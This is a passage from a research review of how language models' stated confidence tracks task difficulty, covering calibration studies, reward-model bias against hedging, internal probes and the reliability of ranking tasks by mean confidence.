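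The models whose confidence responded most to difficulty were different in mathematics. Llama 3.3's confidence was at least 19 points lower on AIME than on MedQA, a slope of at least 0.25, but apparently no lower on SimpleQA than on MedQA. GPT-4o's slope between MedQA and AIME was probably between 0.03 and 0.12. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, got 15 percent of the AIME problems right and stated a mean confidence of at least 69.7 percent. With only 60 problems, the margins of error on AIME accuracy are 6 to 12 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

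Llama 3.3's lower average on AIME also hides many confident errors. Wu and colleagues' own measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), penalises such errors heavily. A right answer with confidence $s$ earns $s$, and a wrong one earns

$$s + \ln(1-s),$$

with $s$ capped at 0.9999. Llama 3.3's average on AIME was −3.81. Its score could only be that low if at least a third of its wrong answers had a confidence of 99 percent or more. Since its mean confidence was at most 61.1 percent, its other wrong answers must have averaged below 50 percent. Llama 3.3 was practically certain of many wrong answers and doubtful about others, which is different from lowering its confidence moderately on every hard problem.

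### Why a nearly solved test looks calibrated

A model that states the same confidence on every question can look perfectly calibrated on an easy set, as in the earlier example of a model that always states 90 percent. This could happen on GSM8K, where many models now get about 95 percent of the arithmetic problems right, so a model that always stated 95 percent would look well calibrated.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each question from three fairly small open models to estimate each model's chance of answering that question correctly. The Brier scores below are the average squared difference between that chance and the model's stated confidence, so lower scores are better.

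| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: Brier score | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 93.3 | 0.044 | 48.8 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | 0.046 | 60.4 | 0.246 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8 | 0.025 | 65.1 | 0.120 |

All three models had much better Brier scores on arithmetic (GSM8K) than on trivia (TriviaQA), but a good score on GSM8K requires almost no self-knowledge. A model with Olmo's accuracy that stated 95 percent confidence on every question would have a Brier score of at most 0.063 on GSM8K and at least 0.21 on TriviaQA. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the chance of success was higher on TriviaQA (0.34 for Olmo and 0.32 for Qwen3-8B) than on GSM8K (0.13 and 0.06), so by that measure both models judged individual questions better on TriviaQA.

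The same caution applies to MedQA, where Wu and colleagues found near-zero ECE for the largest models. A model that got 91.3 percent of the questions right and stated 91.3 percent on all of them would have a BAS of

$$0.913 + 0.087 \times \ln(0.087) \approx 0.70 .$$

GPT-4o, with the same accuracy, also scored 0.70. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than its constant counterpart, with 0.76 against 0.72.

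### Easy and hard sets of the same type

Yang, Wu and colleagues also paired each easy set with a harder one: TriviaQA with a revised version of SimpleQA for factual knowledge, GSM8K with 90 AIME problems for mathematics, and MMLU with GPQA for general exams. The table gives the slope between the upper bounds on mean confidence, which again assumes overconfidence in every bin.

| Model | Facts | Mathematics | Exams |
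|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The confidence of Olmo and Qwen3-8B seems to have varied most with difficulty in factual questions and least in exams, while that of gpt-oss-20b varied about equally in factual questions, exams and mathematics. The figures for mathematics are the most reliable because ECE on GSM8K is below 2 points, leaving little doubt about mean confidence there. Even without the assumption about bins, the slopes in mathematics were at least 0.34 for Olmo, 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b.

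The estimates for facts and exams are rougher, but each model's mean confidence on SimpleQA can be estimated to within a narrow range because the models got almost everything wrong. It was between 36 and 40 percent for Olmo, between 52 and 58 percent for Qwen3-8B, and between 32 and 40 percent for gpt-oss-20b. These averages are far too high for models that got 2 to 4 percent of the questions right, but they are well below the 67 to 94 percent that the upper bounds suggest for Wu and colleagues' models.

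The prompt may explain much of that gap. Yang, Wu and colleagues showed the model only the question and asked it to reason about its uncertainty, then estimate how likely it was to answer correctly, before it gave an answer. Xu and colleagues also got much lower estimates from GPT-4o when they left out the answer, but each estimate covered ten questions. The results from Yang, Wu and colleagues show that a model can also state low confidence on obscure facts when it judges questions one at a time. They don't isolate the effect of leaving out the answer, because the prompt also asked for reasoning and the models were different.

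Training on one type of task may not help with another. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the chance of success from a model's internal activations. The probes show what a predictor can learn from each type of question, though they don't measure stated confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.04 on a harder mathematics set and 0.86 on SimpleQA. To score so badly on SimpleQA, it must have predicted an average success rate of at least 82 percent, when the true rate was 4 percent. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.09 on SimpleQA.

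The GSM8K probe's training data contained few failures, so the probe had little chance to learn to recognize unanswerable questions. Research presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, found a similar limit on calibration training, whose effects carried over to tasks from the same family but not to tasks from another.

### Professional knowledge and formal reasoning

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so researchers can compare types of knowledge without changing the question format. Cacioli (*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, 2026) gave 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. The models stated an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

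Confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (mean AUROC 0.750), and worst in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Factual recall, social subjects and the humanities fell in between, at 0.69 to 0.70. Applied subjects scored clearly higher than every group except factual recall, but no other difference between groups was statistically reliable.

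Cacioli suggests that a model may have a clearer internal sign of whether it knows a specific professional fact than of whether its formal reasoning is correct. In formal reasoning, each step can look plausible and still lead to a wrong answer. The study didn't examine the models' internal states, so this remains a hypothesis.

Difficulty doesn't explain the ordering in any simple way. The models had their lowest mean accuracy (82.8 percent) in applied subjects, where their confidence best separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and their highest (92.2 percent) in the humanities. A high AUROC for professional knowledge doesn't imply that confidence falls steeply as questions get harder. MMLU would be a poor test of that, because mean accuracy differs by less than 10 percentage points across the six groups.

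The results describe the models taken together, not each model individually. Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, and a model's pattern across the six subject groups in one half correlated only weakly with its pattern in the other (median 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, in natural science, but its run was incomplete. Subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups, so labels such as "formal reasoning" may not describe a single ability.

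The first version of this study had a software error that could distort average confidence. When the software could not find a confidence in a response, it recorded 50, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120b's 1,500 responses. If a model stated 90 percent whenever it gave a number, this many defaults would lower its average to about 64 percent. If the defaults were more common on hard questions, they would also make the model's confidence appear to fall with difficulty. The corrected version excludes them.

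### Rare programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) measures difficulty by how rare a programming language is. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. The study tests six models with multiple-choice questions on 37 languages, such as which data types in Perl have a dollar sign before the variable name.

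The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, and averaged these numbers for each language. They also showed models pairs of questions, asked which one the models were more confident of answering, and turned the choices into ratings with systems like those used in chess.

They report that models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did. This resembles the hard-easy effect, but a model that stated the same confidence on every task would also be more overconfident where its accuracy was lower.

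The paper's statistics support its main claim less strongly than the headline suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.775 between overestimation and true performance. This would mean that models overestimate more where they perform better, which is the opposite of the main claim. Judging by its label, the figure may instead be the correlation between the two measures of confidence.

The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values across languages and across models. A p-value of about 0.00000002 fits a correlation of that size across 37 languages but is impossible with six models, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

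The scores from paired questions can't show underconfidence either. The researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so their level depends on the other questions in the comparison, not on a probability of being right. The paper's plot of GPT-4o's stated confidence and accuracy in each language is better evidence, and it supports the claim that confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy in code, at least for multiple-choice questions. The researchers report a weaker effect when models had to write code.

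### Questions with no knowable answer

ConfidenceBench compares four types of question, including the unknowable ones on which models tended to state 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four. This is an exception to the usual hard-easy effect, which would have made it overconfident on the harder types. But the model was probably overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, where its calibration error was larger than its accuracy.

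ConfidenceBench has a single author and 200 questions, about 50 per type. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error on 50 questions is about 7 percentage points. The benchmark can therefore show a large gap between question types, but it can't measure a model's slope precisely.

### What answer format and chance could explain

Two of the three small models seemed to lower their stated confidence more for harder factual questions than for harder exam questions. Llama 3.3 lowered its confidence for harder mathematics questions but not for harder factual recall questions. Subject matter may not be the only cause of these differences, because MMLU, GPQA and MedQA are multiple choice, while SimpleQA, TriviaQA and AIME are not.

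Lucky guesses limit how overconfident a model can look on a multiple-choice test. If a model states 90 percent confidence on every question, its overconfidence will rarely exceed 65 points on a four-option test, because guessing alone gets about 25 percent right, but it can approach 90 points on open questions. The format alone can therefore produce a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA, which uses open questions, than on a multiple-choice exam.

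Lucky guesses don't explain the low slopes on exams, however. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a = k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-k) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}k .$$

If a model knew a share $k$ of the answers to four-option questions and stated an average confidence of $k$, ignoring lucky guesses, its confidence would fall too steeply, by 4 points for every 3 points of accuracy (a slope of 1.33). The options themselves might still raise confidence on hard questions, but none of these studies tested the same questions with and without options.

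Comparing SimpleQA with AIME removes the difference in answer options, but the slopes between the upper bounds on mean confidence still vary widely in Wu and colleagues' results. The slope is 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.19 for GPT-oss-120b, 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.51 for Grok-3. Grok-3's slope is negative because its bound was higher on SimpleQA (93.0 percent) than on AIME (81.8 percent), although it did better on AIME. Options alone therefore can't explain the differences between models.

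Wu and colleagues also gave the models different instructions for the two benchmarks. On MedQA, they told models to analyse the case before choosing an option. On SimpleQA, they told models to give only a short final answer, which gave them little chance to notice a gap in their knowledge. When the researchers instead asked five of the models for three possible answers, with probabilities that had to add up to 1, all five had a better BAS. Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25 while its accuracy stayed about the same, which means that much of its extreme confidence on obscure facts came from how the researchers asked.

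## Why models keep stating high confidence on hard tasks

A high number on a hard question doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the difficulty, since a different prompt made Llama 3.3 state much lower confidence about obscure facts. A model's internal state may differ between questions it can and cannot answer, even if it writes 95 for both.

Mean stated confidence is too high on hard tasks, and it changes too little from easy tasks to hard ones. In the shrinkage model these are separate quantities, the central value and the slope, so what causes one problem may not cause the other.

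### A few favoured numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies. The table gives each model's most common number, how often the model used it, and how often the model was right when it did.

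| Model | Favourite number | Share of replies: MMLU, TruthfulQA | Accuracy at that number: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 40.8, 42.4 | 89, 85, 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 66.1, 69.8 | 83, 79, 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 49.5, 52.1 | 87, 83, 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 33.9, 36.5 | 83, 79, 75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 37.2, 39.9 | 80, 76, 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 53.4, 57.2 | 75, 71, 67 |

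Each model's most common confidence value was the same on all three datasets. Every model stated that value slightly more often on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, although its accuracy was 9 to 14 points lower on TruthfulQA. The accuracies in the last column need checking because they fall by exactly 4 points at every step for all six models, which is very unlikely in real data.

A favourite number flattens the average in a simple way. Let $f$ be the share of replies that use the favourite number $v$, and let $u$ be the average of all the other replies. Then

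$$\text{mean stated confidence} = f\,v + (1-f)\,u .$$

If $f$ and $v$ stay the same from an easy dataset to a hard one, only $u$ can change the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of all questions. If it kept doing so on harder datasets, a 40-point drop in the average of its other replies would lower its mean confidence by less than 13 points.

Replies below 100 percent can still noticeably lower a model's mean confidence. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 70 percent and an ECE of 18 points, so its mean confidence was at most 88 percent. It stated 100 percent confidence on 70 percent of the questions, so its confidence on the rest must have averaged about 60 percent or less.

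Dai and Wang also changed the confidence scale. When they offered a range from 60 to 100 and defined 60 as no confidence, the models' replies stayed near the top. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's replies covered little more than one point. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71 and 83 percent of replies were still multiples of 5. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 percent of replies were clearly outside the permitted range.

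A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Compared with the usual scale of 0 to 100, it lowered average ECE by 2 to 4 points and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in every model. These gains are small next to the errors of 50 points or more that models make on very hard tests.

Dai and Wang attribute the pattern to how often certain numbers appear in training text. Their evidence is that two open models gave much higher probabilities to multiples of 5 than to the other possible numbers. They didn't count numbers in the training text, so the cause remains an inference.

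A habit of writing round numbers also can't explain why stated confidence is so high, because 50 is as round as 95. Rounding alone doesn't flatten the average either, since it changes each reply only slightly. The average stays flat only if the model writes the same high number on hard datasets as on easy ones, and models don't always do that. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, they tended to state a confidence of 25.

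### Higher confidence in their own answers

Chat models read a conversation as messages from a user and an assistant, and the assistant's messages count as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used this format to test whether models favour their own answers. The researchers put the same answer to an MMLU question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for each of the four options.

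Across six open models, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It averaged 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on TruthfulQA. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it was 11 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100 percent. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was about 198 to 315 percent for answers shown as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent for answers shown as the user's. The two highest totals differ by 18 points per option, which matches the difference in stated percentages. When confidence was measured that way, showing the answer as the user's removed about a third of the excess over 100 percent, so most of the overconfidence had another cause.

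The two prompts also differ in wording. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of which message contains the answer.

This bias can't add the same 18 points to every answer, because confidence can't go above 100 and an answer already rated 95 has little room to rise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the clearest increase among wrong answers that the models rated close to 0 when they came from the user. The models rated the same answers up to 60 percent when they were presented as the model's own. This narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers and so makes the slope shallower, whereas an equal increase for every answer would only raise mean confidence.

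*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence to a small set of components inside the network. Their output depends on the answer the model has selected but hardly at all on whether that answer is correct.

A model may also accept almost any answer to a question it can't solve. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested this by having Qwen3-8B judge several alternative answers to each TriviaQA question. The model's total confidence across these answers was higher, on average, for questions it had got wrong. The study measured confidence as the probability of the word "Yes", not as a stated number, but it suggests that high confidence in one answer means little until we know how the model rates the alternatives.

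### Training that discourages doubt

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chat model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training on these scores therefore rewards a chat model for stating high confidence even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

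One remedy trains the reward model to match confidence to the quality of the response, and the other adjusts the reward scores while the chat model is learning. Both reduced ECE and maintained accuracy, which supports the view that the reward was part of the cause.

Later work suggests that the bias is mainly against doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes reward models that scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to otherwise identical answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, but every model tested scored the plain one significantly higher. A correction reduced this bias but also made the reward models more favourable to hedging in general, with a larger effect when they were truly uncertain.

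These two studies concern hedging in words. A model could learn to avoid "I'm not sure" and still write 40 percent when a prompt asks for a number, so the studies don't prove that preference training raises stated percentages.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. They asked the models for a percentage for each of the four options and measured ECE over all the percentages. ECE averaged 39 points for the six base models, 55 for the tuned versions and 61 for the tuned versions in the chat format. Further training made calibration worse, but the base models were already badly calibrated.

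Human preferences can't be the whole cause of that change. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested two families of open models on 22,267 questions after each stage of training. Confident errors increased when the models learned to imitate example responses, before any preference training. They increased again after preference training, and in one family they increased once more after training with automatic checks of whether answers were right. This agrees with the experiment by Damani and colleagues, in which a model rewarded only for right answers came to state 100 percent confidence on practically everything.

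### Poor perception of difficulty

Models may also fail to recognise which tasks are hard for them. *Wrong and More Confident* tests this with 60 graduate microeconomics problems and 38 models. In a separate request, each model rated every problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Average accuracy ranged from 98.7 percent on the easiest problem to 0.3 percent on the hardest.

The ratings correlated with accuracy at only −0.185. The table divides the ratings into four groups and compares accuracy on the original problems with accuracy after the researcher added an irrelevant passage to them.

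| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, passage added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6 | 49.0 |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7 | 53.4 |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4 | 49.1 |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1 | 32.0 |

Models had much lower accuracy on the problems they rated hardest, so their ratings partly reflected actual difficulty. But accuracy was practically the same in the two easiest groups.

The irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Models should therefore have rated the altered problems harder, but they rated them 0.18 points easier on average. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but a meaningful rise in the ratings is unlikely given the data. Accuracy fell most on problems that models had rated easy, partly because models had never solved 42 percent of the problems in the hardest group, so accuracy on those couldn't fall.

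The models rated difficulty rather than stating their confidence. A model could rate a problem 8 because students would find it hard and still expect to solve it, so the study can't directly show what confidence the models would have stated.

Suppose a model turned its ratings into the best possible straight-line forecast of its own accuracy. The forecast would fall by only about 0.03 points for each point that accuracy fell, because this slope equals the square of the correlation between ratings and accuracy. Forecasts averaged over whole datasets could track accuracy more closely, since errors on single problems partly cancel. But the forecasts would average about 60 percent, which was the models' accuracy on the original problems. Poor perception of difficulty can therefore explain why confidence hardly changes, but not why it stays near 90 percent.

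### Information inside the model

Other experiments suggest that models' internal activations contain more information about their chances of answering correctly than their stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations from before it began to answer a question, to predict how often it would answer correctly over 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate.

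Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that the model has a usable signal of its own accuracy, but that the process that produces the stated confidence doesn't use it.

They then used the first probe to correct the second signal. For each question, they changed the activations to push stated confidence towards the probe's estimate of success. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

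Miao and Ungar also report that asking for a solution and a confidence together makes the problem worse. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (a cosine of up to 0.26), but with the joint prompt they were opposed (down to −0.63). Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, the joint prompt requires the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the change must come from the request to solve the problem, not from any written reasoning.

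The evidence from probes has limits. A probe is trained on correct answers that the model doesn't have, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model could use it unaided. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the small cosine is weak evidence of special separation. A probe can also fail on a new type of task. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a probe on arithmetic, and it failed on obscure facts.

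*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the stated number. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and found that it evaluates its answer as soon as the answer ends, before it reaches the request for a confidence rating. It stores the result at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the number. When the researchers replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence question, stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

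Activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10 percent. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how easily the model produced the answer. It was also fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 12 points. The two studies used models of different sizes, and the disconnection Miao and Ungar describe may be weaker in larger models.

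In some models, stated confidence ranks answers as well as a probe does but is less well calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares the two in a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. Their AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but ECE was 4.4 points for the probe and 9.3 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 93 percent came true 70 percent of the time, and those stated at 75 percent came true 44 percent of the time. The probe's advantage here is mainly better calibration, which it could learn because its training included the actual outcomes.

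A smaller model's stated confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of trivia questions, although it got only 57.2 percent right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance, while probes reached as high as 0.837.

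Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. The planned version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, so nearly every training example had a high confidence. When Cacioli included those questions, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. The model stated either 5 or 95 percent on practically every question, and its average confidence of about 50 percent was very close to its accuracy.

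These results imply that mean confidence was about 75 percent on right answers and 26 percent on wrong ones. If those averages stayed the same on other datasets, the slope would be about 0.49, compared with nearly zero before training. But trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and Cacioli warns that this unplanned result needs replication.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that training cut Llama-3-8B's overconfidence from 52 to 5 points, mainly because its final computation steps converted internal states into confidence more accurately. Confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, so the model did not just become more cautious about everything.

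### Which explanations predict a flat line

The explanations make different predictions about the slope and about the overall level of confidence.

| Explanation | Predicted slope | Predicted level |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured numbers | Flat if the model always writes the same number, shallow if some replies still vary | Close to the favoured number |
| Own-answer bias | Unchanged if it adds the same amount everywhere, shallow once answers approach 100 | Too high |
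| Training against doubt | Flat if any doubt costs reward, shallow if correctness also counts | Close to 100 |
| Poor perception of difficulty | Shallow, or flat if the model perceives nothing | Close to the accuracy the model expects on average |
| Unused internal information | Flat if the stated number ignores it, shallow if the number partly uses it | No prediction |

Most of the measured slopes are small but positive, so the strict versions of these explanations, which predict a flat line, fit only a few cases, such as Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval. A shallow slope at high confidence needs at least two causes, one that limits the response to difficulty and one that raises stated confidence. A model would show this pattern if it perceived difficulty poorly and had been trained against expressing doubt, or if it gave a favoured high number in most of its replies.

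The results for GPT-4o help to separate these causes. On the same science questions, its slope was much steeper with answer-free estimation than with the ordinary prompt, so poor perception of difficulty can't explain the lower slope. The change of scale from a percentage to a count out of ten can't explain the whole difference either, because the quiz prompt used the same count and gave a shallower slope than answer-free estimation. GPT-4o evidently had information about difficulty that its ordinary confidence statements didn't reflect.

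## What a weak response to difficulty means for ranking tasks without labels

People who use a model without an answer key can see the confidence it states but not the information it has about its own limits. Suppose a law firm wants to know which of ten sets of contract questions it can leave to a language model. Its lawyers would need weeks to check the answers. The firm could instead average the model's stated confidence on each set and use that average as a forecast of its accuracy.

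### Estimating accuracy and ordering tasks

To predict how many answers will be wrong, the firm needs an estimate of accuracy for each set. If it only wants to start with the safest set, ranking the sets correctly is enough, and that is easier. A model that overstates its accuracy by exactly 30 points on every set still ranks them perfectly, even though its estimates are poor.

Accurate estimates can also put tasks in the wrong order. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of set A right and 82 percent of set B, and its mean stated confidence is 82 percent on A and 80 percent on B. Each estimate is off by only 2 points, but ranking the sets by confidence would make B look harder when A is.

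A low confidence slope alone doesn't make a ranking wrong. If every task's mean confidence lay on one straight line against accuracy, any slope above zero would put the tasks in the right order. Rankings go wrong because tasks lie above or below the line for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### The chance of ordering two tasks correctly

Let $A$ be a task's accuracy and $\bar C$ its mean stated confidence, both as fractions. Then

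$$\bar C = a + bA + e + u .$$

Here $a$ sets the general level of confidence and $b$ is the confidence slope. The offset $e$ is how far this task lies above or below the line, and $t$ is the standard deviation of these offsets across tasks. The last term, $u$, is sampling error. If confidence varies between items with standard deviation $s$ and the task has $n$ items, the standard deviation of $u$ is $s/\sqrt n$.

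Offsets can have many causes. One task's questions may look more familiar than another's, or its answer format may lead the model to state higher confidence. GPT-4o shows an offset when it states higher confidence on SimpleQA than on NQ-open, which is easier.

Now take two tasks whose accuracies differ by $\Delta A$. The model orders them correctly if the easier task has the higher mean confidence. The difference between the two means is

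$$b\,\Delta A + (e_1 - e_2) + (u_1 - u_2),$$

so the general level $a$ cancels out. If the offsets and sampling errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the two brackets together have a variance of $2(t^2 + s^2/n)$. The chance of the right order is therefore

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,\Delta A}{\sqrt{2\,(t^2 + s^2/n)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 percent at zero and approaches 100 percent for large values.

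The table gives the chances from the formula, as percentages, for two tasks that differ by 20 points in accuracy. Each task has 500 items, with a spread of 10 points in confidence between items.

| Slope | No offsets | Offsets of 2 points | Offsets of 5 points | Offsets of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | over 99.9 | 89 | 69 | 60 |
| 0.50 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 92 | 76 |
| 0.90 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

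GPT-4o's slope between high-school and expert chemistry was at most 0.18. Without offsets, even a slope of 0.18 would almost certainly put the two tasks in the right order, because their mean confidence differs by 3.6 points and the sampling error of that difference is only about 0.6 points. With typical offsets of 5 points, the chance of getting the order right drops to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At a slope of 0.90, the same offsets barely lower that chance.

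Using more items per task doesn't solve the problem. At a slope of 0.18 and offsets of 5 points, the chance of the right order is 68.8 percent with 50 items per task, 69.4 percent with 500, and 69.5 percent with an unlimited number. Averaging over items reduces $u$ but not the offset, which is the same for every item in a task.

By the same formula, with 5-point offsets and 500 items, two tasks must differ in accuracy by about 65 points to have a 95 percent chance of being ranked correctly when the slope is 0.18, and by about 13 points when it is 0.90. When the number of items is large, only the ratio $b/t$ matters, so halving the offsets helps as much as doubling the slope.

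The chance of ordering two tasks correctly is higher when they are similar, because their offsets partly cancel. If the offsets have a correlation of 0.8, the chance at a slope of 0.18 rises from 69 to 87 percent. The firm can therefore trust a comparison between two sets of multiple-choice questions on contract law more than one between multiple-choice and open questions.

### Recovering accuracy from confidence

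If the firm knew $a$ and $b$, it could turn mean confidence back into an estimate of accuracy by inverting the line:

$$\hat A = \frac{\bar C - a}{b} = A + \frac{e + u}{b}.$$

This corrects general overconfidence, but it also divides the offset by the slope. An offset of 5 points becomes an error in estimated accuracy of 5.6 points at a slope of 0.90 and 28 points at a slope of 0.18.

With an error that large, the firm could do better by ignoring confidence and guessing the average accuracy for every set. If the accuracies of the ten sets have a standard deviation of 20 points, that guess would typically be off by 20 points, compared with 28 for inverting the shallow line.

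The firm would get better estimates by predicting accuracy from confidence with regression, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. If accuracies and offsets follow normal distributions, the typical error is then about 16 points at a slope of 0.18 and 5 points at a slope of 0.90. At the shallower slope, using confidence reduces the error by only about a fifth compared with guessing the average accuracy for every task.

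### A test on five question sets

Michael and colleagues report accuracy and mean stated confidence for 11 models on several question sets, which allows a small test. Five of the sets are usable: science trivia (SciQ), reading questions from an American college admission test (SAT-EN), true/false trivia (BoolQ), logic questions from the law school test (LSAT-AR), and LifeEval. A sixth set, HaluEval, can't be part of a ranking because it asks models to judge answers that the researchers supplied, which fixed its accuracy at 52.1 percent for every model.

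The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, mean stated confidence for three of the models.

| Question set | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96.9 / 92.0 | 97.6 / 93.4 | 97.6 / 95.4 |
| SAT-EN | 93.1 / 79.4 | 94.2 / 87.1 | 98.8 / 92.7 |
| BoolQ | 85.3 / 93.3 | 84.5 / 95.6 | 84.9 / 99.4 |
| LifeEval | 54.5 / 59.8 | 54.4 / 57.2 | 53.8 / 53.4 |
| LSAT-AR | 36.0 / 85.6 | 95.3 / 99.7 | 96.5 / 98.0 |
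| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Five question sets form ten pairs, and guessing at random which set in each pair is harder would get five right on average. GPT-4o's worst mistake is on the logic questions. It answered 36 percent of them correctly, compared with 93 percent of the reading questions, but was 6 points more confident on the logic questions. Ranking the sets from easiest to hardest by GPT-4o's confidence would put logic third, ahead of reading and life expectancy, when it belongs last.

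Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence ranks four pairs correctly, and each includes LifeEval, where both its accuracy and its confidence were far lower than elsewhere. Its confidence ranks the other four sets in the exact reverse of their true order.

Part of this poor result comes from near-ties in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83 of 86 logic questions right, 171 of 173 reading questions and 971 of 995 science questions. Two more correct answers on the logic test would change the order, so the three pairs these sets form are weak evidence about its confidence. It gets 4 of the other 7 pairs right. DeepSeek-R1 also has three near-ties among the same sets, and gets 5 of the other 7 pairs right.

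Across all 11 models, confidence gives the right order for 67 of 110 pairs, or 61 percent. Without the pairs whose accuracies differ by less than 5 points, it gives the right order for 60 of 93, or 65 percent. These pairs aren't independent, since the same five question sets appear for every model, so the true rate for new tasks could be quite different.

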